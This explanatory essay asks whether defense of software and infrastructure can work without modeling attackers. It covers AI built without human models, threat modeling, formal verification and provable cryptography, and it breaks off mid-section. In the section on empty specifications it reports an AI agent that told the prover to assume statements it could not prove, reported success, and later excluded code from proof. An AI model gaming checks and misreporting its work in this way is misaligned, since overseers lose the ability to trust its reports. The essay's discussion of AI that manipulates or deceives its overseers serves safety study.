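# Whether Cyber and Physical Defense Can Be Done Without Modeling Adversaries

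## What would it mean to defend without modeling adversaries?

Defense, whether of a computer network, a water supply or a population's health, usually starts from some idea of who might attack and how. In AI safety research, the question of whether defense can do without that idea comes from a proposal to build powerful AI systems that know a great deal about science and engineering but very little about minds. Such a system would have no *human models*, meaning no representations of how people think, choose or judge. In stricter versions, it would also have no models of AI systems, including itself. It could design a turbine, but whether it could protect a house from a burglar depends on how much of defense consists of guessing what the attacker will do, which it could not do.

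### The case for AI without human models

Ramana Kumar, of DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the reasons in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine an artificial general intelligence that has designed a mass transit system for a new city. Its operators have also run it on data from a made-up city and then from stranger ones, and the designs look good and come with supporting metrics and arguments. Whether the operators should build the system depends on what the AI knows. If it knows about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what people approve of, the design may look good because of that knowledge, and the operators have only their own approval to check it with. Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audit.

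Passing inspection is weaker evidence that a design is good when knowledge of the inspectors helps bad designs look good. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate designs are good, and good designs always look good. If one bad design in ten also looks good, then a design that passes inspection is good about 91% of the time. If knowledge of the inspectors raises the share of good-looking bad designs to eight in ten, the figure drops to 56%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the material. They admit that leaving out human models does not fully solve the problem, because operators who repeatedly reject and debug flawed systems will tend to end up with one whose flaws they can't see. But they consider this a weaker pressure than a search inside the system for whatever people will approve.

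They also worry about bugs. A programming mistake might turn a bounded task into the endless pursuit of some objective, or flip the objective's sign, and it seems better for that objective to concern puzzles than people. A good psychological model would help a faulty system predict which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will overlook. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write. If a system cares about human values, outsiders can threaten what it cares about. A system that predicts people in detail might also run agent-like processes with aims of their own (they think this extra risk is small), or simulations detailed enough to suffer.

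An entry on the website Arbital describes a closely related idea, the "behaviorist genie", an AI allowed to model minds only with a short list of approved, simple models. The restriction covers AI minds as well as human ones, which matters for defense once some attackers are AI systems. In a comment there, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought the idea improbable enough to set aside until researchers ran out of more urgent problems.

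Kumar and Garrabrant openly acknowledge the difficulties, the worst of which is making such a system useful. People's preferences are the main source of information about what is worth doing, so a system without access to them needs a person, or another system that does not model people, to turn each useful task into a precise specification that makes no reference to humans. These specifications are fragile because they tend to leave out things people care about. The tasks themselves can also reveal information about people. A transit system is built for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains traces of whoever set it. Modeling people may also be the best way to do some jobs well. Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim to settle the matter, but they want more work on the option, which they considered neglected.

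Evan Hubinger, also then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the best-known concrete version of the idea. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes "STEM AI", a model trained purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it never models anything outside those subjects. Whether anyone could enforce this restriction is a separate question, as is whether it would make AI safer on balance. Garrabrant later debated the second question with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah.

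Hubinger is ambivalent about how useful a STEM AI would be. Confining it to technical problems could "massively limit" what it is good for, yet problems such as protein folding are technical, and solving them could cure major illnesses and bring huge economic gains. A STEM AI cannot help align other AI systems with human wishes, because its own safety comes from never thinking about humans. Hubinger fears that it would speed up technology in general, including the technology for building more dangerous AI, without advancing knowledge of how to control that AI.

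### Why defense is a hard test

If a STEM AI could secure software, strengthen power grids and stop epidemics, the trade-off would look much better. Kumar and Garrabrant ask how a machine that proves theorems or manufactures things atom by atom would lead to a better future. Using it to protect what people already have is one of the more plausible answers, and it requires only preventing certain bad things, without a theory of the good life.

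Security specialists, however, describe their work as understanding how an attacker thinks. In *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier (2008) contrasts ordinary engineering, which is about making things work, with security, which "involves thinking like an attacker, an adversary or a criminal". He gives the example of a toy ant farm that came with a card to post to the manufacturer, who would then mail the ants. A friend was surprised that ants came by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card. Tadayoshi Kohno was teaching undergraduates at the University of Washington to think this way, and one of them noticed that a car dealership had handed over her car after a service when she gave only her last name.

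This reflects the distinction between safety and security. In Schneier's usage, recorded in the reading notes *All Security Involves Trade-offs*, safety means protecting assets from accidents, and security means protecting them from intentional actions. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, the computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham describe engineers who guard against random faults as programming Murphy's computer, after the law that whatever can go wrong will. Their paper deals instead with a machine under an opponent's control, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

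One of their cases shows why the difference between accidents and attacks matters. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to work overnight while the mainframe was busy, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN onto the card's magnetic strip. Nothing tied the encrypted PIN to the account number beside it. A thief with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and took the other person's money. Accidental damage to a card would almost never produce a different valid account number next to a working PIN, so years of testing against such damage could have missed the flaw. *Schneider on Security* (by Schneider, not Schneier) attributes the difference to incentives, since people attack when they expect to gain, while thunderstorms and stray particles strike chips at rates that nobody controls.

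Still, the bank may not have needed to understand thieves. It needed to ask what would happen if someone rewrote the strip. Adam Shostack, who has written a book on threat modeling, has long criticized the advice to think like an attacker on roughly these grounds. In *Think Like An Attacker?* (2008), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he compared it to telling people to think like a professional chef, when most have no idea how a chef plans a menu or gets a hundred dinners out in an hour. In *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* (2016), on the same blog, he wrote that American intelligence analysts, with billions of dollars behind them, had misjudged how divided Libya's tribes were, and he doubted that a software developer would do better with a foreign hacking unit. Shostack would have developers start from what they are building, though he adds that defenders should still pay attention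 to what real attackers do.

A reply under the 2008 post, from John Kelsey, comes close to reconciling the two camps. As a consultant, Kelsey often found serious flaws just by sitting down with a system's designer and asking "why can't I do X?" two or three times. The designers usually had all the information they needed to find the flaws themselves, but they liked their systems and spent their time on reasons why attacks would fail. Asking such questions takes a habit of looking for failures, not insight into anyone's motives. But Kelsey also thought that defenders had to learn what tools and resources attackers are likely to have, and recommended books on con men. The slogan therefore covers several kinds of knowledge, and a ban on modeling humans would affect some more than others.

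### Capabilities, worst cases and predictions

A *threat model* is a statement of what defenders want to protect, from whom, and what they assume the attacker can do. The glossary entry *threat modeling* from NIST, the US standards agency, is looser and covers any risk assessment that models aspects of both attack and defense. A threat model also defines what a defense does not attempt. Defenders using the standard model for internet protocols, reviewed in *Internet Threat Model Evolution* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020), assume that the attacker controls the channel between two computers but has not compromised the computers themselves.

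A threat model can contain anything from a bare list of actions to a psychological portrait. It helps to separate three degrees.

- A **capability model** lists the actions open to an attacker, and leaves out motives and habits.
- A **worst-case attacker** is one whom the defender assumes to pick the most damaging action on that list.
- A **behavioral model** predicts what real attackers will choose, given their beliefs, goals, habits and errors.

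Let *A* be the set of possible actions, *d* a defense, and *L(d, a)* the harm that results when action *a* meets defense *d*. The capability model consists only of *A*. Against a worst-case attacker, the defender picks the *d* that minimizes the largest value of *L(d, a)* over all *a* in *A*. A behavioral model adds *p(a | d)*, the probability that attackers who face *d* will choose *a*, so the defender can minimize the expected harm, the sum of *p(a | d) × L(d, a)* over all actions. Because an average never exceeds the maximum, a defense that keeps the worst-case harm below some level also keeps the expected harm below it, whatever the attackers want.

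This guarantee has two weaknesses. It doesn't cover actions missing from *A*, and it depends on someone supplying *L*. That person has to decide, for example, whether leaking psychiatric records is worse than locking doctors out of them for an hour, and better engineering won't settle that. This is Kumar and Garrabrant's specification problem again, but in a small and fairly manageable form, because hospital managers can rank a few dozen outcomes by hand.

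The hospital's login service checks names and passwords before staff can open patient records. A capability model of its attackers starts with the inputs that can reach it. Anyone on the internet can enter any text in the name box, send malformed requests, try thousands of passwords from many machines, or fill in the password-reset form. An engineer can compile this list from the code and the network diagram without considering who would want to do these things.

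Standards bodies publish lists of the same kind. *FAPI 2.0 Attacker Model* (Fett, 2025) covers protocols for granting access to data in high-risk settings. One of its attackers can take part as a normal user, tamper with messages on their own machines, and send links that honest users then visit. Another controls the whole network. Neither can break encryption without the key. Fett aims to exclude every attack that the listed powers allow, in any combination, rather than list concrete threats, because new ones keep turning up in protocols this complex. This worst-case assumption also covers users, who all click on bad links in the model, so nobody has to predict which of them will.

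For the hospital, a worst-case analysis looks for the reachable input that would do the most harm. It might be a string in the name box that the database runs as a command, returning every patient's file. Finding that string requires searching through the program's behavior but no knowledge of criminals.

The same assumption changes how the service should store its passwords. In the dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, one character proposes encrypting the password file and hiding the key somewhere else, so that a thief has to steal two things. The other objects that if the computer can reconstruct the passwords, a thief may also be able to, and looks for a way to check passwords without storing them. A service that never stores the passwords doesn't have to guess where thieves will look, as it would if it hid a key.

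Criminals also attack by phone, and neither the code nor the network diagram shows which employee they would call. Jones (2026), in *Threat groups ramp up social-engineering attacks against healthcare sector*, reported that hackers with links to well-known crime groups were tricking workers into giving up their credentials over the phone. According to IntelFusions' *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (2026), which summarizes research by the security company Palo Alto Networks, the callers claim to be from the IT department and to be fixing a login problem. Within minutes they have the employee's password and have registered their own device as the second login factor.

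After such a call, the login service receives a correct password and a valid second factor, so an analyst who looked only at inputs would find nothing wrong. Fett's model covers neither how users prove who they are nor human errors that give away secret keys. A defender could add phone calls to *A* and assume that any employee will tell a caller anything. This takes no psychology, but it means treating every login that relies on a secret people can say aloud as insecure. A hospital that keeps its passwords has to predict what callers will do, perhaps by training the staff they are most likely to pick, and such predictions go out of date. The company tracks the web addresses that these groups set up to impersonate their targets. In August 2026, financial firms appeared about twice as often as healthcare organizations, but in September healthcare was ahead.

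### The people who are not attacking

Attackers are a small minority of the people who use a login service, and a restriction on human models also removes knowledge of everyone else. *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* describes what Hedström and colleagues found in two small Swedish county hospitals. Caregivers stuck their passwords on paper above their computers, someone had written one on the wall of a consultation room, and the patient registration system stayed logged in all day for everyone to use. These people meant no harm and wanted quick access to patient information. An engineer who didn't know about such habits might well require twenty random characters and a new login every few minutes. That design is strong against an attacker on the network, but staff on a busy ward would soon write the password on the wall.

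Current US password rules rest on knowledge of ordinary users. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid services from requiring mixtures of character types or scheduled password changes. They require at least 15 characters where the password is the only safeguard, and a check of each new password against a blocklist of common, expected or compromised ones. The agency's reasoning, quoted in Malwarebytes' *Your passwords don’t need so many fiddly characters, NIST says*, is that a person who would have chosen "password" will probably choose "Password1" when a site insists on a capital letter and a number. Attackers know this and guess accordingly, so the rule against requiring character mixtures draws on a model of users and, through it, a model of attackers.

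The program that enforces the password rule only counts characters and compares strings. People studied how other people choose passwords and reduced the findings to a minimum length and a blocklist, which the program applies without representing why "Password1" is a bad choice. Kumar and Garrabrant ask for this division of labor, in which humans turn a problem about humans into one that a system can solve without modeling minds. The example also shows the leak they warned of. A blocklist built from real breaches records what people find easy to remember, and a capable enough system could learn something about those people from reading it.

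## Does a proof of correctness stop attacks nobody imagined?

The engineer defending the hospital's login service has to find the harmful string in the name box before a criminal does. *Formal verification* could make that search unnecessary. It uses a computer to check a mathematical proof that a program meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. The proof can cover every possible input, including future attacks that testers didn't think to try.

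### How a proof covers inputs nobody tried

Suppose a function takes two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, and returns *x* if *x* is greater than *y*, and *y* otherwise. Its specification requires the result to be one of the two numbers and at least as large as both. If *x* is greater than *y*, the function returns *x*, which meets the requirement. If not, *y* is at least as large as *x*, and the function returns *y*, which also meets it. These two cases cover every pair. With 64-bit numbers there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, far more than anyone could test. Proofs about real programs have thousands or millions of steps, so people use a small program called a proof checker to check them.

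The usual notation is the Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, which *VerusEval* (2026) uses to assess specifications written by language models. P is a condition on the inputs (the precondition), C is the program, and Q is a condition on the outputs (the postcondition). The triple holds if, whenever the input satisfies P and C finishes, the output satisfies Q.

Both qualifications matter to a defender. Attackers have no reason to send only inputs that satisfy P. If the engineer's precondition is that names contain only letters, the proof doesn't cover a name with a quotation mark in it, which is what an attacker would try. Code that faces the internet therefore needs a precondition that any string of bytes satisfies. The triple also doesn't cover runs that never finish, so it can hold even if a request can hang the login service. Ruling that out requires a separate proof that the program always finishes.

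### Ruling out injection without naming it

In a code injection attack, the attacker's input ends up running as part of the program. One example is the string that the hospital's database runs as a command. Another is a buffer overflow, in which the input runs past the end of its reserved memory and overwrites whatever is next to it. As engineers made the early overflow attacks harder, attackers learned to assemble new behavior from fragments of a program's own code. A defender who tries to list such techniques will probably miss some.

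Researchers in formal methods have long known an argument that makes the list unnecessary:

1. The specification forbids at least one behavior that some program on this machine could produce. Call it BAD.
2. Suppose that some input lets its sender run code of their choice.
3. The sender could then send code that produces BAD.
4. So there is an input on which the program violates its specification.
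5. The proof shows that no such input exists, so the supposition in step 2 is false.

An internet service that adds positive numbers might have a specification that defines the right answer to every request, or one that requires only that every answer be positive. Someone who could inject code could make the service return zero, which violates both specifications. A proof that the service meets either one therefore rules out code injection by any technique, including those nobody has invented yet. The engineer needs no behavioral model of the attacker, and the capability model is just that the attacker can send anything.

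The weaker specification still permits many wrong answers, including some that leak secrets. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a missing bounds check in a widely used cryptographic library that let attackers read secret keys from a computer's memory (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, *The HACMS program*, 2017). An attacker using a flaw like this can read memory but can't run code, so step 3 fails. If the adding service had such a flaw, it might answer "2 + 2" with a piece of the administrator's password, written as a positive number. The weaker specification would allow that answer, though the full one would not.

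Specifications can permit backdoors in the same way. Suppose the login service's specification requires it to admit every registered user who gives the right password. A programmer could make the service also admit anyone who types a certain twenty-letter phrase, and it could still be proved correct. The proof would even rule out code injection, since injected code could lock a registered user out. But anyone who knows the phrase can get in without injecting code. The specification should also have required the service to reject everyone else.

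### A correct program can still leak secrets

Even a program that meets the full specification of its outputs can leak secrets. Suppose the hospital emails a ten-letter code to staff who have forgotten their passwords. The service compares the code typed in with the real one letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch. This meets the specification "accept exactly when the codes match", but the check takes slightly longer for each correct letter at the start. An attacker who can measure the delay can find the letters one at a time, with at most 26 tries each, and so needs at most 260 tries instead of up to 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion). The delay is a *side channel*, an effect that leaks secrets and that the specification doesn't mention.

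*Noninterference* forbids a program from revealing anything about its secrets to an attacker. Let *x* be the input the attacker can see or choose, *s* the secret, and *O(x, s)* everything the attacker can observe when the program runs. Noninterference requires *O(x, s) = O(x, s′)* for every *x* and every pair of secrets *s* and *s′*, so changing the secret changes nothing the attacker observes. Ordinary correctness concerns one run at a time, but noninterference compares two, so a program can return the right output on every run and still violate it.

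Applying the definition takes some judgment. A strict version would rule out the reset service, because even a yes or no depends on the secret code. Someone has to decide which disclosures are acceptable, perhaps one yes or no per guess and five guesses per hour. Someone also has to decide what *O* includes, and that choice amounts to a model of the attacker's capabilities. If *O* includes only the program's answers, the engineer can prove that the letter-by-letter comparison leaks no more than a safe one would, but the proof fails if *O* also includes running time.

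Programmers usually deal with timing by writing "constant-time" code, which for the reset service would mean comparing all ten letters on every attempt. But compilers can turn constant-time source code back into code that branches on secrets, as Karthikeyan Bhargavan explains in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). Cryspen, where Bhargavan works, maintains verified cryptographic software. It tries to prevent such changes through careful coding but proves nothing about side channels in the compiled program.

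### The assumptions beneath a proof

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its developers proved that its code meets a full specification, and they publish their assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The page covers engineering, but each assumption also implies something about what attackers can't do.

| What the proof assumes | When an attacker may have an opening |
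|---|---|
| About 340 lines of handwritten ARM assembly are correct. | The lines contain a mistake. |
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions. | The attacker can tamper with the chip, overheat it, or use behavior missing from the model. |
| The code that manages caches and address lookups is correct and doesn't affect the kernel's behavior. | A stale entry sends the kernel to the wrong memory. |
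| About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a proper starting state. | Something goes wrong before the proof begins to apply. |
| The developers found every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses to behave normally. | They missed one. The proof checker doesn't force completeness here. |
| No device other than the processor and its memory-management unit writes to memory directly, or any that does behaves well. | The attacker controls a network card, or its driver, and overwrites the kernel. |
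| For secrecy only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. | The attacker can measure time. |

The developers know that the last assumption is false. Their secrecy proof covers the places where the kernel stores data but not timing. They say this omission is standard for such proofs, which "can never be absolute". They also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that their software checked the proof correctly, and they consider these two assumptions much safer than the rest.

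Other tools may deserve less confidence. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), by Tobias Philipp of the German security company secunet, reports soundness defects in three proof checkers and five automatic solvers. Such a defect can lead a tool to accept a false claim as proved.

Defenders can use a list like this to find trouble only if they can tell which assumptions might fail. Spectre, disclosed in January 2018, showed how hard that is. In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) describe a program that checks that a position *i* lies inside a list before reading the entry there. An engineer could prove from the code that the read affects only those parts of the processor's cache (its small, fast memory) that hold the program's own variables. But many modern processors guess the result of the check and run ahead before it finishes. If the guess was wrong, they discard the answer, but the cache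 keeps a trace of the read. An attacker can choose an *i* beyond the end of the list, so that the processor briefly reads a secret stored there. If later instructions use the secret to pick another memory location, the attacker can recover the secret by timing which locations have become fast to read.

The proofs remained true after Spectre because they were about a model of the processor, which the real processor had never quite matched. Murray and van Oorschot see the same pattern in row-hammer attacks, which change a memory cell without writing to it, although formal models assume that only a write can change it. They point out that an engineer who adds speculative execution to the model has no guarantee that some other exotic processor feature won't appear next year.

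### What people mean by "secure"

Much of the disagreement over proofs comes from the word "secure", for which Murray and van Oorschot give three possible meanings. It could mean that a system withstands the attacks people actually carry out over some period, all possible attacks, or all attacks by someone with specified powers of computation and observation. Formal proofs provide the last of these, which is the worst-case guarantee from the previous section. The public tends to take the word to mean security against all possible attacks. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found that Google listed over 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free".

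Murray and van Oorschot compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which people discover only after a loss. Even experts need time to understand these assumptions. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it. Assumptions can also be implicit. Murray and van Oorschot describe a proof that programs on an ARM processor can't leak data to one another. Its model includes registers and memory but no clock, so the proof covers only attackers who can't measure time. A reader would have to work that out from about 7,000 lines of definitions.

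*When is a Verified Program Secure?*, a post from the University of Washington's programming-languages group (UW PLSE), raises a more basic objection. Correctness relates a program to its specification, but security also depends on where the program runs, who uses it and why. A messaging app has to keep its users' words private, while for an online marketplace, staying online may matter more. Some properties don't belong to the program at all. For example, whether speculative execution leaks a secret depends on the processor and perhaps on what else is running on the machine. The post concludes that security is a property of people and their goals, needs and rights, and that any proof of it remains subject to their changing needs and the threats they face.

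This is a good reason to keep people in charge of specifications, but a weaker reason to think that defenders must predict attackers. The post recommends starting from a threat model, and its example adversaries are someone running malware on the same machine, someone with physical access, and someone trying to extract information remotely. These examples describe attackers' capabilities and positions but not their motives or habits. People's needs matter mostly in deciding what to protect, which hospital staff can do without knowing who the attackers are.

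### Verified systems under attack

The best-known trial of verified software against people trying to break it was HACMS, a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Under its threat model, as Fisher and colleagues describe it, the attackers had complete knowledge of the system, including its source code, but no physical access, and the researchers assumed that the hardware was correct.

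HACMS began by giving professional penetration testers, the Red Team, six weeks of unrestricted access to unmodified vehicles. They found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. In one demonstration, they connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved that the software was memory safe, meaning it never reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to use. They also proved that it dropped every malformed or unauthenticated message, and that every valid message reaching the craft eventually took effect. The Red Team spent another six weeks on this version, with full documentation, and failed to break in.

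In the next, harsher test, the quadcopter's mission computer now ran seL4, with the critical code in one compartment and an ordinary Linux system running an unverified camera application in another. Boeing engineers set up an unmanned helicopter similarly. The researchers gave the Red Team administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, as if an injection attack had already succeeded. After six weeks, the team had neither escaped from the compartment nor disrupted either vehicle. During one flight, the testers attacked the quadcopter from on board and destroyed the camera application, but the craft kept flying.

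These impressive results don't show how much of the improvement came from proof. The original quadcopter had almost no security, while its new software rejected unauthenticated messages and was partly written in languages that prevent memory errors. Much of that would have helped without proofs, and nobody tested a quadcopter with the same redesign but no proofs. The rules also excluded physical and hardware attacks, and jamming could still keep valid messages from arriving. The test in which attackers started inside is better evidence for verification, because to reach the flight controls, the testers had to get past the separation that seL4's developers had proved.

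Software in everyday use has given similar results over a longer period. HACL* is a library of verified cryptographic code used in Firefox and Linux. According to Bhargavan, who helped build it, the library has about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified source and 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code, or about 1% of the total. From 2017 to 2026, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified code, for example in parts that handle the different orders in which processors store bytes. Bhargavan mentions no bugs in the verified implementations. Cryspen's newer library, libcrux, has had several bugs, including one in a fallback routine that Bhargavan wrote for certain processors and one in an unverified wrapper around HACL* code.

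Cryspen benefits when verification has a good reputation, and the record contains only bugs that someone noticed. But testers outside the company found the same pattern in CompCert, a verified C compiler. Fisher and colleagues report that by 2011, researchers using a tool that generates random test programs had found 325 bugs in C compilers. The ones in CompCert were in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware. In about six CPU-years of searching, the researchers found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code.

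### When AI writes the proofs

Verification was long rare because it took so much work. According to Fisher and colleagues, seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of C took two person-years to design and write and eleven more to prove correct, and another nine went into methods and tools. The proof is about 480,000 lines long.

By late 2026, AI had greatly reduced the effort this takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026) and produced about 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

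The team took its specifications from 239 entry points in existing tests for fuzzing, the practice of running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. It turned what each test expected into a formal property that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (an internal check written by the programmer). Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof checker Rocq verified them.

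The injection argument applies here even though nobody involved needed to describe an attacker. Anyone who could run their own code inside one of these test programs could make it crash, but the proofs show that no input under the size limit does that. The guarantee is narrow, as EconoTimes notes. It covers single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a model standing in for Linux. An application might call the same library in a way that no test does. The proven properties also don't rule out a library returning a wrong answer without crashing.

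OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that, while verifying existing software, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In one case the proofs covered more than crashes, showing that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code matches the published standard for its format.

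Two more projects soon extended this to other processors. On October 30, 2026, Leip, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced an end-to-end proof about a Linux program compiled for x86, the architecture of most desktop computers. Less than two weeks later, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, reported that AI agents at Google DeepMind had proved key security properties of the unmodified machine code of the Signal messaging protocol's main implementation. (The next section explains the special way that proofs about cryptographic schemes define their attackers.) The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine definitions that people have to trust.

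### Wrong and empty specifications

A valid proof can establish almost nothing. *VerusEval* points out that any program meets a specification if the precondition is impossible to satisfy or if every output satisfies the postcondition. Specialists call such a proof vacuous.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, showed that a program an AI system labels "verified" may not have been checked for correctness. They used a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to reproduce an earlier method for generating verified programs, and ran it ten times on each of 164 small programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the results. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, so the verifier had confirmed properties such as that the program would finish, but not that it computed the right answer. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification.

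The other 98.1% were not necessarily worthless. Vempaty and colleagues caution that a programmer can write a meaningful postcondition directly into the code, and their check would reject it. The method they reproduced also never aimed at full functional proofs. In a second experiment, they built their own system, which required every program to refer to a separate specification. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. In their example of how this can happen, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore passes verification.

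Software can catch some empty specifications, such as rules that pass only because the situation they cover never arises. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the idea to Beer and colleagues, who gave an efficient way to detect such rules in 2001. Commercial verification tools now check for them routinely. No such tool can tell that a meaningful rule is the wrong one, because that depends on what people wanted the system to do.

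*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes this problem in security software that AI agents wrote under Philipp's supervision. The proof system confirmed all 49,280 statements it had to check, but one program, for the remote-login protocol SSH, derived its encryption keys with two inputs in the wrong order. The initial exchange with another computer worked, and the error appeared only when the first encrypted message came out garbled. Standard test data revealed that a routine in another program, for encryption meant to resist quantum computers, was correct for the smallest setting but wrong for the larger ones.

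Ordinary use exposed both mistakes because the programs stopped working properly with data or software from elsewhere. It doesn't expose a gap that only an attacker would use. A login service with a secret phrase works normally for everyone who doesn't know the phrase, so testing it against other systems would find nothing. The remaining way to find such a gap is to read the specification and ask what it permits, much as Kelsey did with the designers in the previous section.

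The writer of the code may also exploit the gap. During Philipp's project, an AI agent that couldn't prove some statements inserted commands telling the prover to assume them, then reported success, but a human reviewer noticed. After Philipp forbade the trick, the agent began excluding parts of the code from proof. Philipp's later system prevents the agents that implement approved specifications from changing them, but it can't protect against a specification that was already wrong when someone approved it.

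### Who writes the specification?

As proofs take less effort to produce, more of the work lies in deciding what to prove. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expected the difficulty to move to defining the specification, because a proof checker will reject any mistakes a language model makes in a proof. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, think this has now happened (*The proof is in the spec*, 2026).

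This would suit a STEM AI, and it fits the division of labor that Kumar and Garrabrant asked for. Finding a proof requires mathematics and knowledge of the machine. A person can write the specification, or take it from a published standard or an existing test, as Anthropic and Theorem did. The person still has to understand what the AI has proved, and reading 26,000 trusted lines is a lot of work, though far less than reading 6.5 million.

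That person needs to know what is worth protecting and from whom it must stay secret. They also need to know what an attacker can send, observe and touch, which is mostly technical knowledge. Spectre's discoverers had to understand how processors run instructions before knowing whether they are needed, and an AI that knew nothing about minds could in principle search for the next mismatch between a chip's behavior and the model of it. The hospital would still have to decide which leaks matter most.

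Deciding which attacks to exclude takes some knowledge of attackers. HACMS excluded physical attacks because a remote attack can hit many vehicles at once, while a physical attack on the same scale would take more resources. That judgment is about attackers' resources and requires no theory of what they want. It could still be wrong for a single helicopter that someone badly wants to bring down.

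## How does cryptography define an attacker without describing one?

Cryptographers treat an attacker as any algorithm that stays within set resource limits. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) explains that these limits are usually on running time, *t*, and the number of queries, *q*. A query is a request to the system, such as a request to encrypt a chosen message. The definition covers algorithms that criminals already use as well as ones that nobody will ever write. It is a capability model that assumes a worst-case attacker and is precise enough for proofs.

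### The chosen-plaintext game

It isn't enough that attackers can't find the key, because a cipher could keep its key safe and still leak messages. Cryptographers use a stricter test. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, counts an encryption scheme as broken if an attacker can tell whether the encrypted message was 0 or 1. The usual definition takes the form of a game:

1. A referee picks a random key and a random bit *b*, which is 0 or 1, and keeps both secret.
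2. The attacker sends two messages of equal length, *m₀* and *m₁*, and gets back the encryption of *m_b*. The attacker can do this up to *q* times, choosing each pair after seeing the earlier answers.
3. The attacker guesses *b*.

Random guessing is right half the time, so the attacker's *advantage* is 2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. A scheme is secure for a given budget if no algorithm within that budget gets more than a tiny advantage.

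Because attackers in the game choose the messages, nobody has to estimate what a real attacker already knows. Suppose the hospital sends test results as an encrypted "positive" or "negative", padded to the same length, and its scheme always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. An attacker first submits the pair "negative" and "negative", then the pair "negative" and "positive". If the two ciphertexts match, *b* is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The attacker's advantage is therefore 1, even if the underlying cipher is excellent. To prevent this, a scheme has to encrypt the same message differently each time, usually by including something random.

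### Turning an attacker into a solver

Nobody can prove outright that every algorithm will lose this game. Damgård's *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography* points out that nobody knows how to prove that any concrete problem is hard in the required sense. Cryptographers instead prove that winning would be at least as hard as solving some problem that people have long tried and failed to solve.

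Bellare describes such a proof, called a *reduction*, as a wrapper. Suppose someone has a program *P* that breaks a protocol based on RSA, a widely used encryption function. The cryptographer wraps *P* in code that feeds it inputs and uses its answers, then proves that the combined program breaks RSA itself. If nobody can break RSA, *P* can't exist. The wrapper uses only *P*'s outputs, so the proof works for every such *P*, regardless of how it was designed or what its designer wanted.

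How much a reduction guarantees depends on how much work the wrapper adds. In Damgård's notation, an attack that takes time *T* gives a solution to the hard problem in time *f(T)*. Suppose the best known way to break RSA with a certain key size takes 2⁸⁰ steps. If *f(T)* is about *T*, an attacker needs about 2⁸⁰ steps or a new way to break RSA. If *f(T)* is *T²*, the protocol may be just as strong, but the proof guarantees only 2⁴⁰ steps, which an ordinary computer can do within an hour.

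### What the bound looks like for a real cipher

A *block cipher* is a function *F_K* that uses a key *K* to scramble a block of bits, here 128, into another block of the same size. A simple randomized scheme encrypts a one-block message *m* by picking a random block *r* and sending *r* together with *F_K(r) ⊕ m*, where ⊕ compares two blocks bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The receiver, who knows *K*, recomputes *F_K(r)* and removes it to recover *m*.

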